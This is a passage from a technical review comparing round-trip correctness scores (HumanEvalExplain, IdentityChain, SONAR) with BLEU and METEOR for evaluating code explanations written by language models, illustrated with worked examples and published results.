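They describe HumanEvalExplain as a special case of their method that omits sampling explanations and programs. That description fits GPT-4, which had a single attempt, but the other models had 20.

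### Lift

A generator can sometimes write the right code without help from any explanation. To separate what the explanation contributes, Allamanis and colleagues replace it with a text that carries no information, written ε, such as "TODO: Implement." They then subtract the score the generator gets with ε from the round-trip score:

Lift(x) = RTC(x) − E over x̂ ~ M⁻¹(ε) of sim(x̂, x)

As an invented example, suppose a generator, given the header of `has_close_elements` and an empty comment, writes a correct function in 12 of 20 attempts, a score of 0.6. With explanation A it succeeds 19 times, so the lift is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35. With explanation B it succeeds once, so the lift is 0.05 − 0.6 = −0.55. With "This function processes a list of numbers" it succeeds 12 times, so the lift is 0.

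A positive lift means the explanation helped the generator, and a negative lift suggests it misled the generator. A lift near zero is ambiguous, because the explanation may be uninformative or the code may be so easy that no explanation could have helped. If the generator had succeeded in all 20 attempts without an explanation, even a perfect explanation would have had a lift of 0. Lift is therefore more informative for code that is hard to guess from its surroundings. Allamanis and colleagues call lift a weak measure of how well a model describes code. On HumanEval, they found lifts from −0.2 to 30.4 percentage points among seven models.

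HumanEvalExplain has no such baseline. Its pass@1 includes every problem the generator would have solved from the header alone, so two models may have equal scores even if their explanations helped by very different amounts.

### How the method developed

Allamanis and colleagues trace the principle to property-based testing, in which programmers check a general rule instead of individual examples. One such rule is that compressing and then decompressing a file must return the original. Machine translation has a similar practice called back-translation, in which a system translates text into another language and back, mostly to produce extra training data.

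In 2021, Chen and colleagues could score generated programs automatically by running them, but they had no comparable test for generated docstrings. They trained a version of their Codex model to write docstrings from code and graded 1,640 of its docstrings by hand, ten for each HumanEval problem. They counted a docstring as correct if it specified the code uniquely and accurately without copying it. Of these docstrings, 20.3% passed, compared with 32.2% of the programs from a matching model that wrote code from docstrings. The most common faults were omitting an important detail, such as the need to round to two decimal places, and inventing an unrelated task from the function's name.

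Chen and colleagues also tried back-translation, but they used it to choose between programs, not to score docstrings. A code-writing model wrote several candidate programs from a human docstring. The docstring-writing model then estimated how probable the original docstring was given each program, and they chose the program with the highest estimate. This beat picking a program at random, but it did worse than picking the one whose words the code-writing model had rated most probable on average. Because the method went from text to code and back to text, it didn't test whether a program could be rebuilt from its explanation.

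In 2023, HumanEvalExplain reversed the round trip so that it starts from code and ends with code that can be run. Muennighoff and colleagues thank Arjun Guha, a programming languages researcher, for discussions about chaining tasks to avoid BLEU.

Later that year, *Beyond Accuracy* (Min, Ding and colleagues, 2023) introduced IdentityChain, which links several such steps. A model writes a program from a human docstring, describes that program in a new docstring, writes another program from the new docstring, and continues for any number of rounds. The Test Output Match score compares neighboring programs by the share of test inputs on which both give the same output. If a program crashes, the full error message counts as its output. The programs that follow A and B agree on four of the seven unit tests, so their score would be 4/7, or 0.57, whereas pass@1 gives B a score of 0.

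They chose this score because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons, so comparing only passes and failures would overstate their agreement. They propose averaging the score after one round over all problems to measure how accurately a model explains code. The model always takes its most probable next word, so the same input always produces the same output, and the chain can stop as soon as a program or docstring repeats.

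IdentityChain starts from the model's own program, which may be wrong, so an accurate explanation of a wrong program can pass. Suppose a model misreads the docstring of `has_close_elements` and writes the program with `>`. Explanation B would then accurately describe that program, and the rebuilt function would match the program on every test. Min and colleagues call such a model self-consistent though inaccurate. HumanEvalExplain starts from a known correct function, so it would score B as a failure.

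This difference may also explain why the two groups reached such different conclusions about how round-trip results relate to ordinary code generation. Min and colleagues studied eleven models and concluded that more accurate ones are not necessarily more self-consistent. Allamanis and colleagues, who began with correct code, found that round-trip scores and ordinary pass@1 ranked seven models similarly on HumanEval, with a rank correlation of 0.90.

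By 2026 researchers were also using round trips to check formal specifications, which are precise statements of what a program must do that software can verify. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) reports that a system called Clover checks whether code, docstring and formal annotations agree by reconstructing one from another. It also cautions that a successful return trip is not always reliable evidence that the outward translation was correct. *claimcheck* (2026) describes Monty, a system in which one model puts a generated specification into words and another compares those words with the original request, clause by clause. Monty uses a model's judgment instead of unit tests. Dristi and Dwyer's translation experiment is closer to HumanEvalExplain, but it rebuilds the original Python program in Java.

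Some tests with "round trip" in their name involve no explanation. *Can LLMs Compress (and Decompress)?* (Maveli, Vergari and Cohen, 2026) presents one of them, RoundTripCodeEval. The benchmark gives a model the code of a compression algorithm, such as run-length encoding, which turns "aaab" into three a's and one b. The model must predict the compressed output for a given input, or work backwards from the output to the input, sometimes given only the code for the opposite direction. It uses 250 inputs and four algorithms, and an answer counts only if it matches exactly. Maveli and colleagues found that models often get each direction right separately but fail to recover the original over the whole trip. The benchmark tests how well a model traces code in both directions, and it provides no score for an explanation because the model never describes the code in words.

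## Do the two methods rank explanations differently?

The two methods rank explanations A and B differently. BLEU-4 scores the wrong one higher, while the round trip scores the right one higher. That pair was invented, with wording that guarantees the conflict, so it can't show how often the methods disagree on explanations that models write. Only two published studies appear to have scored such explanations both ways. Muennighoff and colleagues did so for one model in six programming languages. Dristi and Dwyer did so for eleven models' summaries of Python functions, using their own round-trip score, SONAR.

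### One model in six languages

OctoCoder wrote 20 explanations of each function and rebuilt one program from each explanation, which gave its pass@1. For the text metrics, Muennighoff and colleagues compared every explanation with the function's docstring, kept the highest of the 20 scores, and averaged these over the 164 functions. The table gives all scores out of 100 and the average length of the docstrings.

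| Language | pass@1 | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4 | METEOR | Docstring length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 35.1 | 7.1 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 354 |
| JavaScript | 24.5 | 7.0 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 352 |
| Java | 27.3 | 6.3 | 0.0 | 7.2 | 357 |
| Go | 21.1 | 6.1 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 365 |
| C++ | 24.1 | 6.4 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 352 |
| Rust | 14.8 | 8.1 | 0.0 | 9.4 | 231 |

Rust ranks last by pass@1 but first by both BLEU-1 and METEOR. The rank correlation with pass@1, calculated from these figures, is −0.03 for BLEU-1 and −0.14 for METEOR. Taken alone, these correlations suggest that word overlap is unrelated to whether an explanation works.

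Most of this disagreement comes from Rust, whose rank differs by five between pass@1 and BLEU-1. That difference contributes 25 of the 36 in the sum of squared differences. Without Rust, the rank correlation is 0.7 for BLEU-1 and 0.5 for METEOR. This is weak evidence of agreement, because a random ordering of five languages would reach 0.7 or more about 12% of the time and 0.5 or more about 22%. The other five languages also lie within one point of each other on BLEU-1 and on METEOR, so small changes in score could reorder them.

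Rust's text scores are probably high because its docstrings are the only ones without example calls. Muennighoff and colleagues left them out because Rust code is already long and every Rust function declares the types of its inputs. In the other languages, the example calls add text like `[1.0, 2.0, 3.0]` to the reference, which an explanation in ordinary sentences rarely contains.

Leaving the example calls in the reference cuts the BLEU score for a word-for-word copy of the descriptive sentence in the `has_close_elements` docstring from 1 to 0.43, as calculated earlier, and the METEOR (2005 version) score from almost exactly 1 to 0.57. Rust's lead over the average of the other five languages is much smaller, about 23% on BLEU-1 and 27% on METEOR, so the lack of examples in Rust's docstrings could easily account for it. Muennighoff and colleagues call this the likely cause. They don't report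 the obvious check of deleting the example calls from the other languages' docstrings and scoring the same explanations again.

Rust's low pass@1 is also partly due to OctoCoder being worse at writing Rust. In a separate task, OctoCoder wrote code directly from human docstrings instead of explanations. Its pass@1 was 46.2 in Python, 39.2 in JavaScript, 38.2 in Java, 35.6 in C++, 30.4 in Go and 23.4 in Rust. This is the same order as in the round trip, except that JavaScript and Java swap places (rank correlation 0.94). Rust made up only 1.2% of the training data of StarCoder, the model from which Muennighoff and colleagues made OctoCoder. The round trip may therefore rank the languages mainly by how well OctoCoder writes code in them.

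A rough correction is to divide the round-trip score by the direct one. OctoCoder's round-trip score, using its own explanations, is 76% of its direct score in Python and about 63% in both Rust and JavaScript, so Rust no longer stands out. The order of languages also depends on the model. GPT-4's worst language in HumanEvalExplain was C++, with a pass@1 of 38.4, compared with 42.7 for Rust.

The table also averages pass@1 over all 20 attempts at a function, but reports only the best of the 20 text scores. If OctoCoder had written A 19 times and B once for `has_close_elements`, and the rebuilt code always followed the text, the highest BLEU-1 against the docstring's sentence would be B's 0.89, and pass@1 would be 0.95. With B 19 times and A once, the highest BLEU-1 would still be 0.89, but pass@1 would be 0.05. Averaging the 20 text scores would have made the comparison fairer.

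### The zeros for BLEU-2, BLEU-3 and BLEU-4

A single short explanation often scores zero, but these scores are averages over 164 functions, taken after choosing the best of 20 explanations, and they are zero even for two-word sequences.

Very little overlap would produce a higher number. Explanation A shares five words with the full `has_close_elements` docstring, counting "true" and "false". If it also shared a single word pair, its BLEU-2 would be 4.6 out of 100. Two functions with such an explanation would lift the average over 164 functions to 0.1. English descriptions of the same function should share pairs like "a list" or "the number" much more often than that.

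Muennighoff and colleagues don't state how they split the texts into words, whether they smoothed zero counts or which software they used, so the cause of the zeros is unknown. The faults that Shi and colleagues found in older versions of NLTK raised scores, so they can't explain the zeros. The brevity penalty partly explains why BLEU-1 is also low, since a short explanation loses most of its score against a long docstring.

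Whatever the cause, the table gives a usable ranking only for METEOR and for BLEU-1, which ignores word order. It provides no evidence about BLEU-4, the version most people mean by BLEU.

### How SONAR scores correctness

SONAR gives each summary four scores, for correctness, abstraction (leaving out implementation details), conciseness and fluency. Correctness is the round-trip score. Dristi and Dwyer compute it as follows:

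1. They extract from the original function the minimum that a generator needs to write a compatible one. This is the function's name, its parameters and return value with their types, and any imports.
2. A generator, Gemini 2.5 Flash, writes a new function from the summary and this context.
3. A fuzzer, which is a program that produces test inputs automatically, creates a set of inputs, and SONAR runs both functions on each of them.
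4. The score is the share of inputs on which the two functions return identical outputs.

In symbols, if x is the original function, x̂ the rebuilt one and T the set of inputs, then

Correctness = (number of inputs t in T with x(t) = x̂(t)) / (number of inputs in T)

HumanEvalExplain has each model rebuild code from its own explanations, while SONAR uses the same generator for every model's summaries. SONAR also doesn't need unit tests, which very few of the available code-summary pairs have.

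Like IdentityChain's Test Output Match, the score gives partial credit, so B would again get 0.57 on the seven HumanEval tests. The amount of credit depends on the inputs. A fuzzer might also produce lists with one number or none, and both functions return False for these because there are no pairs to compare. If 40 of 100 inputs were like this, B would score at least 0.40 however badly it did on the rest.

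SONAR also doesn't limit length as HumanEvalExplain does, and it scores conciseness separately from correctness. A summary can therefore earn a high correctness score by going through the code line by line. Dristi and Dwyer found that Gemini's summaries often did this, listing implementation steps and reusing words from the source code.

Most summarization datasets contain code that cannot run, so Dristi and Dwyer assembled 500 Python functions, using all 164 problems from the HumanEval benchmark and 112 functions each from the MBPP and BigCodeBench benchmarks and The Vault dataset. The eleven summarizers ranged from CodeT5, a small model with 220 million parameters, to Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The nine that could follow instructions wrote summaries under three prompts.

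### Pairs of summaries of the same function

To check the correctness score, Dristi and Dwyer sampled 100 pairs of summaries, with both summaries in a pair describing the same function. For each pair, they separately chose the more correct summary or answered "Not Sure". They made the same choice on 84 pairs, and SONAR gave the chosen summary the higher score in 96% of these, or about 81.

For comparison, two stronger models read the code and rated each summary's correctness from 0 to 1. Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with the human choice on 51% of the pairs and Claude Opus 4.8 on 60%. Ties counted as disagreement, which may explain part of this poor result, because a model that rates summaries one at a time can easily give two similar ones the same score.

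The 96% figure is limited because the judges were the people who built SONAR, although neither saw the other's choices or SONAR's scores. It also excludes the 16 pairs on which the judges did not reach the same verdict. These were the closest calls, so the figure covers only pairs in which one summary was clearly better.

These 84 pairs could be used to test BLEU and METEOR directly. Each pair has two texts about one function and a human judgment of which is more correct, so any metric that scores the other text higher has mis-ranked them. But Dristi and Dwyer report no BLEU or METEOR results for the pairs. They tested the text metrics only against the success of later tasks.

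### Which score predicts a working result?

For those tasks they sampled 50 functions from HumanEval and 50 from MBPP and collected the summaries of them. The reference for BLEU and METEOR was the benchmark's own description of the problem. Language models then used the summaries in four ways:

- **Optimization:** a model writes the fastest program it can that does what the summary describes. Success means that the program works.
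- **Translation:** a model writes a Java version from the summary of a Python function. Success again means that the program works.
- **Test writing:** a model sees the summary and the function's signature and writes ten assertions, which are statements of what the function should return for given inputs. The measure is the success rate.
- **Retrieval:** a search model uses the summary of a Python function to find the matching Java function in a collection. The score is 1 if the right function comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on.

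Three models performed each task. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and the outcome, averaged over the three.

| Task | Summaries | SONAR correctness | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | 1,085 | 0.59 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Translation | 1,414 | 0.41 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Test writing | 2,152 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Retrieval | 1,414 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

On the first three tasks, the correctness score predicts success far better than either text metric. On optimization, correctness accounts for about 35% of the variation in the success ranking (the squared rank correlation), while METEOR accounts for about 2%. Dristi and Dwyer also report that when correctness rises by one standard deviation, the odds of a working program multiply by 2.62 in optimization and by 1.90 in translation.

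METEOR's correlations with optimization and test writing are statistically significant, but with more than a thousand summaries, even a very weak correlation can be significant. BLEU-4's correlation with translation is negative and statistically significant, so summaries that repeated more of the reference's phrasing tended to do slightly worse on that task.

Matching by meaning helped only a little. BLEURT and BERTScore compare numerical representations of two texts, so a paraphrase can score well. BLEURT had the highest correlation of the five reference-based metrics on each task, with 0.15 for optimization, 0.02 for translation, 0.20 for test writing and 0.14 for retrieval. BERTScore did worse than BLEURT on all four. Failure to recognize paraphrases is therefore only part of the weakness of BLEU and METEOR, since a metric that handles paraphrase still depends on the reference.

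The correctness score, like METEOR and BLEU-4, did not correlate significantly with how much faster the optimized program ran. The correlations were −0.05 for the correctness score and METEOR, and 0.06 for BLEU-4.

### How circular is the comparison?

Optimization and translation both require a model to write a working program from the summary, which is almost what the correctness score measures. A summary that lets Gemini rebuild a function in Python will probably also let another model write it in Java. The coefficients of 0.59 and 0.41 therefore show that one round trip predicts another. This is useful to people building translation tools, but it isn't independent evidence that the score measures explanation quality.

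Test writing is a better check of whether the correctness score captures something beyond the ability to regenerate code, because the model states what the function should return and doesn't rebuild it. The correlation of 0.41 on that task is the best evidence that it does. Retrieval involves no code generation, and the score predicts almost nothing there. Dristi and Dwyer attribute this to the search models, which compare text representations and never check what the code does. Only their abstraction score did better than BLEURT in retrieval.

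Gemini 2.5 Flash also has several roles in the study. It is the generator behind the correctness score, one of the three models that perform optimization, translation and test writing, and one of the eleven summarizers. If the score merely captured which summaries suit Gemini, it would predict Gemini's results well and the other models' badly. The three models' coefficients vary too little for that, with standard deviations of 0.05 for optimization, 0.07 for translation and 0.06 for test writing. One of three values can be at most about 1.4 standard deviations below their average, so the lowest coefficient must be at least about 0.5 for optimization and 0.3 for the other two tasks.

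Dristi and Dwyer also replaced the generator and rescored 1,000 summaries. The rank correlation between the new and original correctness scores was 0.89 when Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote the code and 0.88 when OLMo-32B-Instruct did. On average, a summary's score changed by 0.042 with Qwen and 0.055 with OLMo. The order of the summaries is thus fairly stable, but small gaps between summarizers may not be. Under the plain prompt, Gemini's summaries averaged 0.88, Kimi's 0.87 and those of Phi-3.5 Mini, a much smaller model, 0.82. The swap results aren't separated by summarizer, so a Gemini generator may still slightly favor Gemini's summaries.

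Pooling summaries of up to 100 functions of varying difficulty can also make the correctness score look better than it is. For example, an easy function and a hard one might each have two equally good summaries. If a generator succeeds with both summaries of the easy function and fails with both of the hard one, correctness scores are high for the first pair and low for the second. If the translations succeed and fail in the same pattern, the correlation is high even though no summary is better than another. Some of SONAR's advantage may come from this shared difficulty. Dristi and Dwyer recalculated each correlation while holding their other three scores constant, and the correlations for correctness kept most of their strength, at 0.55 for optimization, 0.37 for translation and 0.33 for test writing. But that calculation doesn't hold function difficulty constant.

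Pooling also puts the text metrics at a disadvantage. A BLEU score depends on the length and style of the reference, so 0.2 can be good for one function and poor for another, just as Rust's scores aren't comparable with Python's. Ranking the summaries of each function separately and then averaging the coefficients would remove both effects. The pooled gap between 0.59 and 0.07 probably overstates how much better the round trip is at ordering explanations of the same code.

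One way to avoid the circularity is to have people use the summaries. Stapleton, Gambhir and colleagues (2020), in *A Human Study of Comprehension and Code Summarization*, gave some participants human-written summaries of a method and others machine-generated ones. Participants performed significantly better with the human-written summaries (p = 0.029), but there was no evidence that they perceived a difference in quality. Their performance did not correlate with BLEU or with ROUGE, another word-overlap metric. This result supports the low correlations for text metrics without relying on a code generator, but it can't show whether a round trip would have predicted their performance any better.

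### A ranking of models by both methods

Neither direct comparison ranks several models by both text metrics and the correctness of code rebuilt from their explanations. Muennighoff and colleagues computed text scores only for OctoCoder. Dristi and Dwyer published the average correctness for each of their eleven summarizers, but not the average BLEU and METEOR scores. They had reference descriptions for the HumanEval and MBPP functions, so they could have computed those averages and compared the two rankings.

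The low correlations for single summaries don't determine how that comparison would turn out. METEOR agreed with human judges far better on whole translation systems than on single sentences, and the same could happen with code explanations unless the metric consistently favors one model's style or length.

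## Why do text overlap and working code come apart?

A text metric can give a correct explanation a low score or a wrong explanation a high one. Six causes lead to these errors in single explanations, and some can also make a metric rank models in the wrong order. As before, the worked scores below ignore case and punctuation and use the 2005 version of METEOR with exact matches only, unless stated otherwise.

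### Correct explanations in other words

A function can be described correctly in many ways, but a test set usually contains only one description of it. Mastropaolo, Ciniselli and colleagues (2023) note in *Evaluating Code Summarization Techniques* that translation researchers usually collect several valid translations of each sentence and have people check them. Researchers who score code explanations usually use only the comment the programmer left.

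Mahmud, Faisal and colleagues (2021), in *Code to Comment Translation*, give a real example from a collection of Java methods. The reference was "this method sets the text for the heading on the component", and a model called CodeBERT wrote "sets the heading caption". They don't print the method, but it might look like this:

```java
void setHeading(String text) { heading.setText(text); }
```

A programmer could rebuild that line of code from either sentence. But the two sentences have no three consecutive words in common, so the model's BLEU-4 is 0. Its BLEU-1 is 0.13, because its sentence has four words to the reference's eleven and so incurs a heavy brevity penalty. Its METEOR score is 0.25.

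Paraphrase can only lower the score of correct text. Metrics that compare meaning reduce this problem, but in the SONAR results even the best of them predicted working code poorly, so there must be other causes.

### One word that changes the answer

Python's `range(a, b)` stops just before b, so this function returns 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 for the inputs 1 and 4:

```python
def sum_range(a, b):
    return sum(range(a, b))
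```

Suppose the docstring is "Return the sum of the integers from a to b, not including b." One explanation drops the word "not", and another replaces "sum" with "total".

| Change to the docstring's sentence | Correct? | BLEU-4 | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not" left out | no | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| "total" in place of "sum" | yes | 0.79 | 0.92 |

Code that follows the first explanation returns 10 instead of 6 and fails nearly every test, yet both metrics score that explanation slightly higher than the correct one. METEOR's synonym stage corrects the ranking here because WordNet lists "sum" and "total" together, which raises the correct explanation's score to almost exactly 1, but the wrong explanation still scores 0.93.

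This happens because BLEU and the 2005 METEOR give every matched word the same weight. Mastropaolo and colleagues cite earlier researchers who objected to this equal weighting. The 2011 METEOR gives more weight to content words, but "not" is so common that it would probably count as a function word, so leaving it out would lower the score even less.

Nobody appears to have measured how often a single wrong word spoils a generated explanation, but omissions are common. Mahmud and colleagues hand-labeled 535 summaries from three models older than today's language models. Missing information was the largest group of errors, at 28%. Some of the missing details were not critical, so not every omission would break a function rebuilt from the summary.

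### Purpose, mechanism and edge cases

A programmer often writes a docstring about what a function is for, while a model that sees only the code describes what it computes. The HumanEval problem `car_race_collision` is an extreme case. Its docstring is about 100 words long and describes counting the collisions between two groups of n cars driving toward each other on an endless road. The solution is `return n**2`. "Returns the square of n" fully explains that code, and any competent generator would rebuild the function from it. Scored against the docstring, however, that explanation gets a BLEU score of practically 0 and a METEOR score of 0.03.

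Docstrings also leave out behavior that tests check. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Code Summarization via ChatGPT*, used a function called `mostFrequentEven` while looking for a good prompt. This rewritten version behaves the same way:

```python
def mostFrequentEven(nums):
    counts = Counter(n for n in nums if n % 2 == 0)
    if not counts:
        return -1
    top = max(counts.values())
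    return min(n for n in counts if counts[n] == top)
```

The reference is "Given an integer array nums, return the most frequent even element." It omits that the function returns the smallest of the even numbers tied for most frequent, and −1 if the array has no even numbers.

The invented explanation "Return the most frequent even element of nums" has a BLEU-4 of 0.49 and a METEOR score of 0.65. Adding the missing rules, "the smallest one if several tie, or -1 if there are none", lowers BLEU-4 to 0.25 and METEOR to 0.58. But a generator needs those rules to reproduce the original code's behavior. Code generated without them might return 4 for the list [4, 4, 2, 2], where the original returns 2.

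Sun and colleagues ran into the same problem when choosing a prompt. ChatGPT's first, long answer for `mostFrequentEven` mentioned both rules, but the researchers wanted comments that resembled the references, so they tried shorter formats on 50 functions. They chose a prompt asking for one sentence, which had a BLEU score of 10.66, compared with 4.83 for a prompt asking for at most 40 words. The METEOR scores were nearly the same, at 13.36 and 13.01. For `mostFrequentEven`, ChatGPT's one-sentence answer mentioned neither rule, while its answer to the 40-word prompt included the −1.

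### References that describe the code badly

Most large datasets pair each function with whatever comment appeared above it in a public repository. *Optimizing Datasets for Code Summarization* (Vitale, Mastropaolo and colleagues, 2025) includes a Java method from Funcom that collects the root features of two transcripts, one on each side of a split, and returns them as a set. Its reference comment is "Invoked AFTER the command is executed." A correct explanation, such as "Returns the root features of the split transcripts", shares only the word "the" with that reference.

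Researchers damaged other references when they processed the comments. In *Are We Building on the Rock?* (2022), Lin Shi, Fangwen Mu and colleagues sorted faults in the code and comments into twelve types and wrote a program to find them. The program flagged between 31% and 66% of the pairs in four popular datasets, including pairs with faults in the code, such as empty methods and duplicates. Faults in the comments alone affected 25% to 41% of pairs. In Funcom, "Returns the high-value for an item within a series" had become "returns the high value" because the processing kept only the first line. The reference for one method that opens a file was "description of the method".

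A bad reference usually lowers the score of a good explanation, but it can also raise the score of a bad one. Three models trained on uncleaned data all described one method as "returns the value for the cell at code column index code and". The two stray uses of "code" were probably left over from web formatting in the training comments. The description still got a BLEU score of 53, and it would have scored higher if the reference had contained the same stray words.

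Vitale and colleagues directly measured how much the reference matters by testing their models on just over 200 Java functions. Each function had two valid descriptions, the original docstring and one that developers had written from scratch for the benchmark.

| Training data | BLEU-4, original docstrings | BLEU-4, new docstrings | METEOR, original | METEOR, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL-CodeSum | 11.72 | 6.41 | 17.84 | 14.28 |
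| Funcom | 14.25 | 5.93 | 17.61 | 12.95 |

The models' summaries are the same in both columns, but BLEU-4 falls by about half when the reference changes. The Funcom model scores higher than the TL-CodeSum model on BLEU-4 with the original docstrings but lower with the new ones, while the TL-CodeSum model scores higher on METEOR with both. The gaps between the models are small for a test of this size, so the BLEU-4 reversal could be chance. The fall in scores is much larger and probably reflects style, since both models learned from comments that programmers wrote during ordinary work, like the original docstrings.

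The same study suggests that outright mismatches between code and comment are less common than the worst examples imply. Vitale and colleagues used SIDE, a score from −1 to 1 for how well a summary fits its code, on versions of the two datasets that Shi and Mu's program had already cleaned. Only 7% of pairs in TL-CodeSum and 9% in Funcom scored below 0.5. Training on the best-fitting half of the pairs worked about as well as training on a random half.

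A reference can fit its code and still be a poor description. *Source Code Summarization in the Era of Large Language Models* (Sun, Miao and colleagues, 2024) had 15 volunteers rate references and generated summaries from 1 to 5 without knowing which was which. The references averaged 3.19 in Java, 3.56 in Python and 3.05 in C, and in each language at least three of the four models scored higher. Once a model's comments are better than the programmers' own, further improvement moves them away from the reference, a problem that *Large Language Models are Qualified Benchmark Builders* (2025) also raises. *Precision in Practice* (2026) handles this by relying on text metrics for benchmarks whose references have passed an industrial review, and adding a language model as judge for open-source projects, where the references vary in quality.

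### Points for stock phrases

Consider a queue with a fixed capacity:

```java
boolean isFull() { return size == capacity; }
```

If the reference is "Returns true if the queue is full", the wrong explanation "Returns true if the queue is empty" has a BLEU-4 of 0.81 and a METEOR score of 0.86. The correct explanation "Checks whether the queue has reached its capacity" has a BLEU-4 of 0 and a METEOR score of 0.26. Most of the wrong explanation's score comes from matching "returns true if the", an opening that fits thousands of methods.

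Gros and colleagues measured how high an explanation can score this way. They took the 1,000 largest projects on GitHub and drew 5,000 random pairs of Java methods at each of three levels of closeness. For each pair, they treated one method's comment as a model's output and scored it against the other's. They also scored 40 pairs of comments on equivalent methods from different libraries.

| The two comments describe | Mean BLEU (0–100) |
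|---|---|
| methods from different projects | about 3 |
| different methods in the same project | a few points higher |
| different methods in the same class | about 22 |
| equivalent methods in different libraries | about 32 |

A comment from a different method in the same class scores about 22, which was close to the best published results on some datasets at the time. Gros and colleagues had removed getters, setters and repeated versions of one method, so those don't explain the score. Comments from equivalent methods score only about ten points higher, although that figure comes from few pairs with unusually short comments. Scores in the low twenties therefore can't show that a model understood the method.

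Gros and colleagues also built a system that returns existing comments without generating any text. For each test method, it finds the most similar method in the training data and returns that method's comment. It scored 45.6 on one version of DeepCom, against 44.6 for a Transformer model, and 32.7 on one set of Python functions, against 32.5. On CodeNN it scored only 7.6, against 20.4, probably because the data come from Stack Overflow, which discourages repeated questions. A retrieved comment may still describe the test method perfectly when the training data contain a near-copy of that method.

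### No code in the formula

BLEU and METEOR compare two texts, so a change to the code can't change the score. Suppose a programmer raised a tax rate and forgot to update the docstring, "Return the price with 20% tax added":

```python
def with_tax(price):
    return price * 1.25
```

The correct explanation, "Return the price with 25% tax added", has a BLEU-4 of 0.49, while an exact copy of the outdated docstring scores 1. Testing a function rebuilt from each explanation would reverse that order, because the test compares its outputs with those of the real code. BLEU scores the correct explanation too low and the outdated one too high, and better matching of words or meanings could not fix this because the reference itself is outdated.

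Some newer scores take the code into account. Robinson and Kummerfeld gave a language model the code and asked it to rate each summary. Its ratings predicted people's overall ratings better than the other metrics they tried, and worked just as well without a reference summary. Mastropaolo and colleagues developed SIDE, which also uses the code. They trained a model to place a Java method close to its own comment and far from unsuitable ones, and found that its score captures something that word overlap misses.

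A metric that takes the code into account can still mis-rank summaries. When Sun and colleagues (2024) scored summaries from four models, SIDE ranked StarChat-β first in Java and C, as BLEU did, although the volunteers had rated it last. SIDE learned to recognize suitable comments from examples in public repositories, so it may have learned their style as well as their meaning. It also doesn't run the code, so it can't test whether a described condition holds.

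### When wrong scores become wrong rankings

Scoring errors misrank models only when they favor one model's style. In the following example, the models and numbers are made up. One model learned from docstrings and imitates them well, while the other is a general model that explains code more accurately but with different wording.

| Invented model | Explanations that are correct | Mean BLEU, correct ones | Mean BLEU, wrong ones | Mean BLEU, all |
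|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on docstrings | 60% | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| General | 85% | 0.135 | 0.035 | 0.12 |

Within each model, BLEU works as intended, and correct explanations average 0.10 more than wrong ones. Between the models it fails, because even the first model's wrong explanations outscore the second model's correct ones. The average for either model is

mean BLEU = s + g × a,

where a is the share of correct explanations, g is what being correct adds to the score (0.10 here), and s is what the model earns from its style alone (0.24 for the first model and 0.035 for the second). The general model is 25 percentage points more accurate, which is worth 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.025. The other model's style is worth 0.205 more. BLEU ranks the two correctly only if the gap in style is smaller than the gain from accuracy, and here it is about eight times larger.

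Errors that affect all models equally cancel out in this comparison. For example, an outdated docstring lowers both models' scores on the same function, and Rust's shorter docstrings should raise every model's score on Rust. Random errors shrink as the test set grows. If each explanation's score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error of the mean is about 0.016 over 164 functions and 0.0016 over 15,000. A larger test set does not reduce s, so it only makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

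Paraphrase and stock phrases directly affect s, because a model trained on docstrings has learned their vocabulary, openings and length. Edge cases also affect s if one model habitually mentions them and another doesn't. Even noise in the references can favor a model that learned the same noise.

Models with similar training should therefore be safer to compare. Mahmud and colleagues trained three models on the same 400,000 Java methods, except that one could not process about a fifth of the data. CodeBERT scored highest on BLEU, METEOR and ROUGE-L. It also did best in the hand labeling, with the most acceptable summaries and none unrelated to the code. However, the labelers judged summaries against the reference comments, so their labels would have shared some of the metrics' errors.

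Comparisons between trained and general models look different. Sun and colleagues (2023) compared ChatGPT with three models on 14,918 Python functions. The three models had been trained on comments from the same dataset.

| Model | BLEU | METEOR |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5 | 20.0 | 14.7 |
| CodeBERT | 18.7 | 12.4 |
| NCS | 15.8 | 10.6 |
| ChatGPT, one-sentence prompt | 10.28 | 14.40 |

ChatGPT is far behind on BLEU and nearly level with the best model on METEOR. An example from Sun and colleagues shows how this can happen. A function opens a connection to a Druid broker, a kind of database server, and the reference is "Establish a connection to druid broker". CodeT5 wrote "Get the connection to druid broker", which Sun and colleagues consider the wrong verb. ChatGPT used the right verb and added that the function returns the connection object. By the formulas given earlier, BLEU-4 is 0.51 for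 CodeT5 and 0.20 for ChatGPT, while METEOR is 0.66 for CodeT5 and 0.85 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's extra words lowered its BLEU score much more than its METEOR score, as the padding did for explanation B. Sun and colleagues ran no tests and collected no ratings, so we can't tell from the table which ranking is right.

The gap persists with newer models. In *Transformer-Assisted LLM-Based Source Code Summarisation*, Phillips, Hall and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on 399,999 Java methods and reached a BLEU-4 of 33.57. They then prompted four larger language models to summarize methods from the same dataset. These models' summaries averaged about 27 words, compared with 9 for the programmers' summaries, and their BLEU scores were much lower than their BERTScore results would suggest. Phillips and colleagues attribute this partly to the brevity penalty, but that penalty applies only to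 texts shorter than the reference, and longer texts lose points through lower precision.

Two changes to the prompt raised the scores. Asking for about nine words cut the average length to 13 words and raised the scores slightly. Showing the larger model the small model's summary as an example helped more, raising BLEU-4 by 7.8% for CodeLlama. The small model's summary may have supplied facts as well as phrasing. Phillips and colleagues had neither human ratings nor tests of rebuilt code, so their results can't show whether the explanations improved or were just better imitations.

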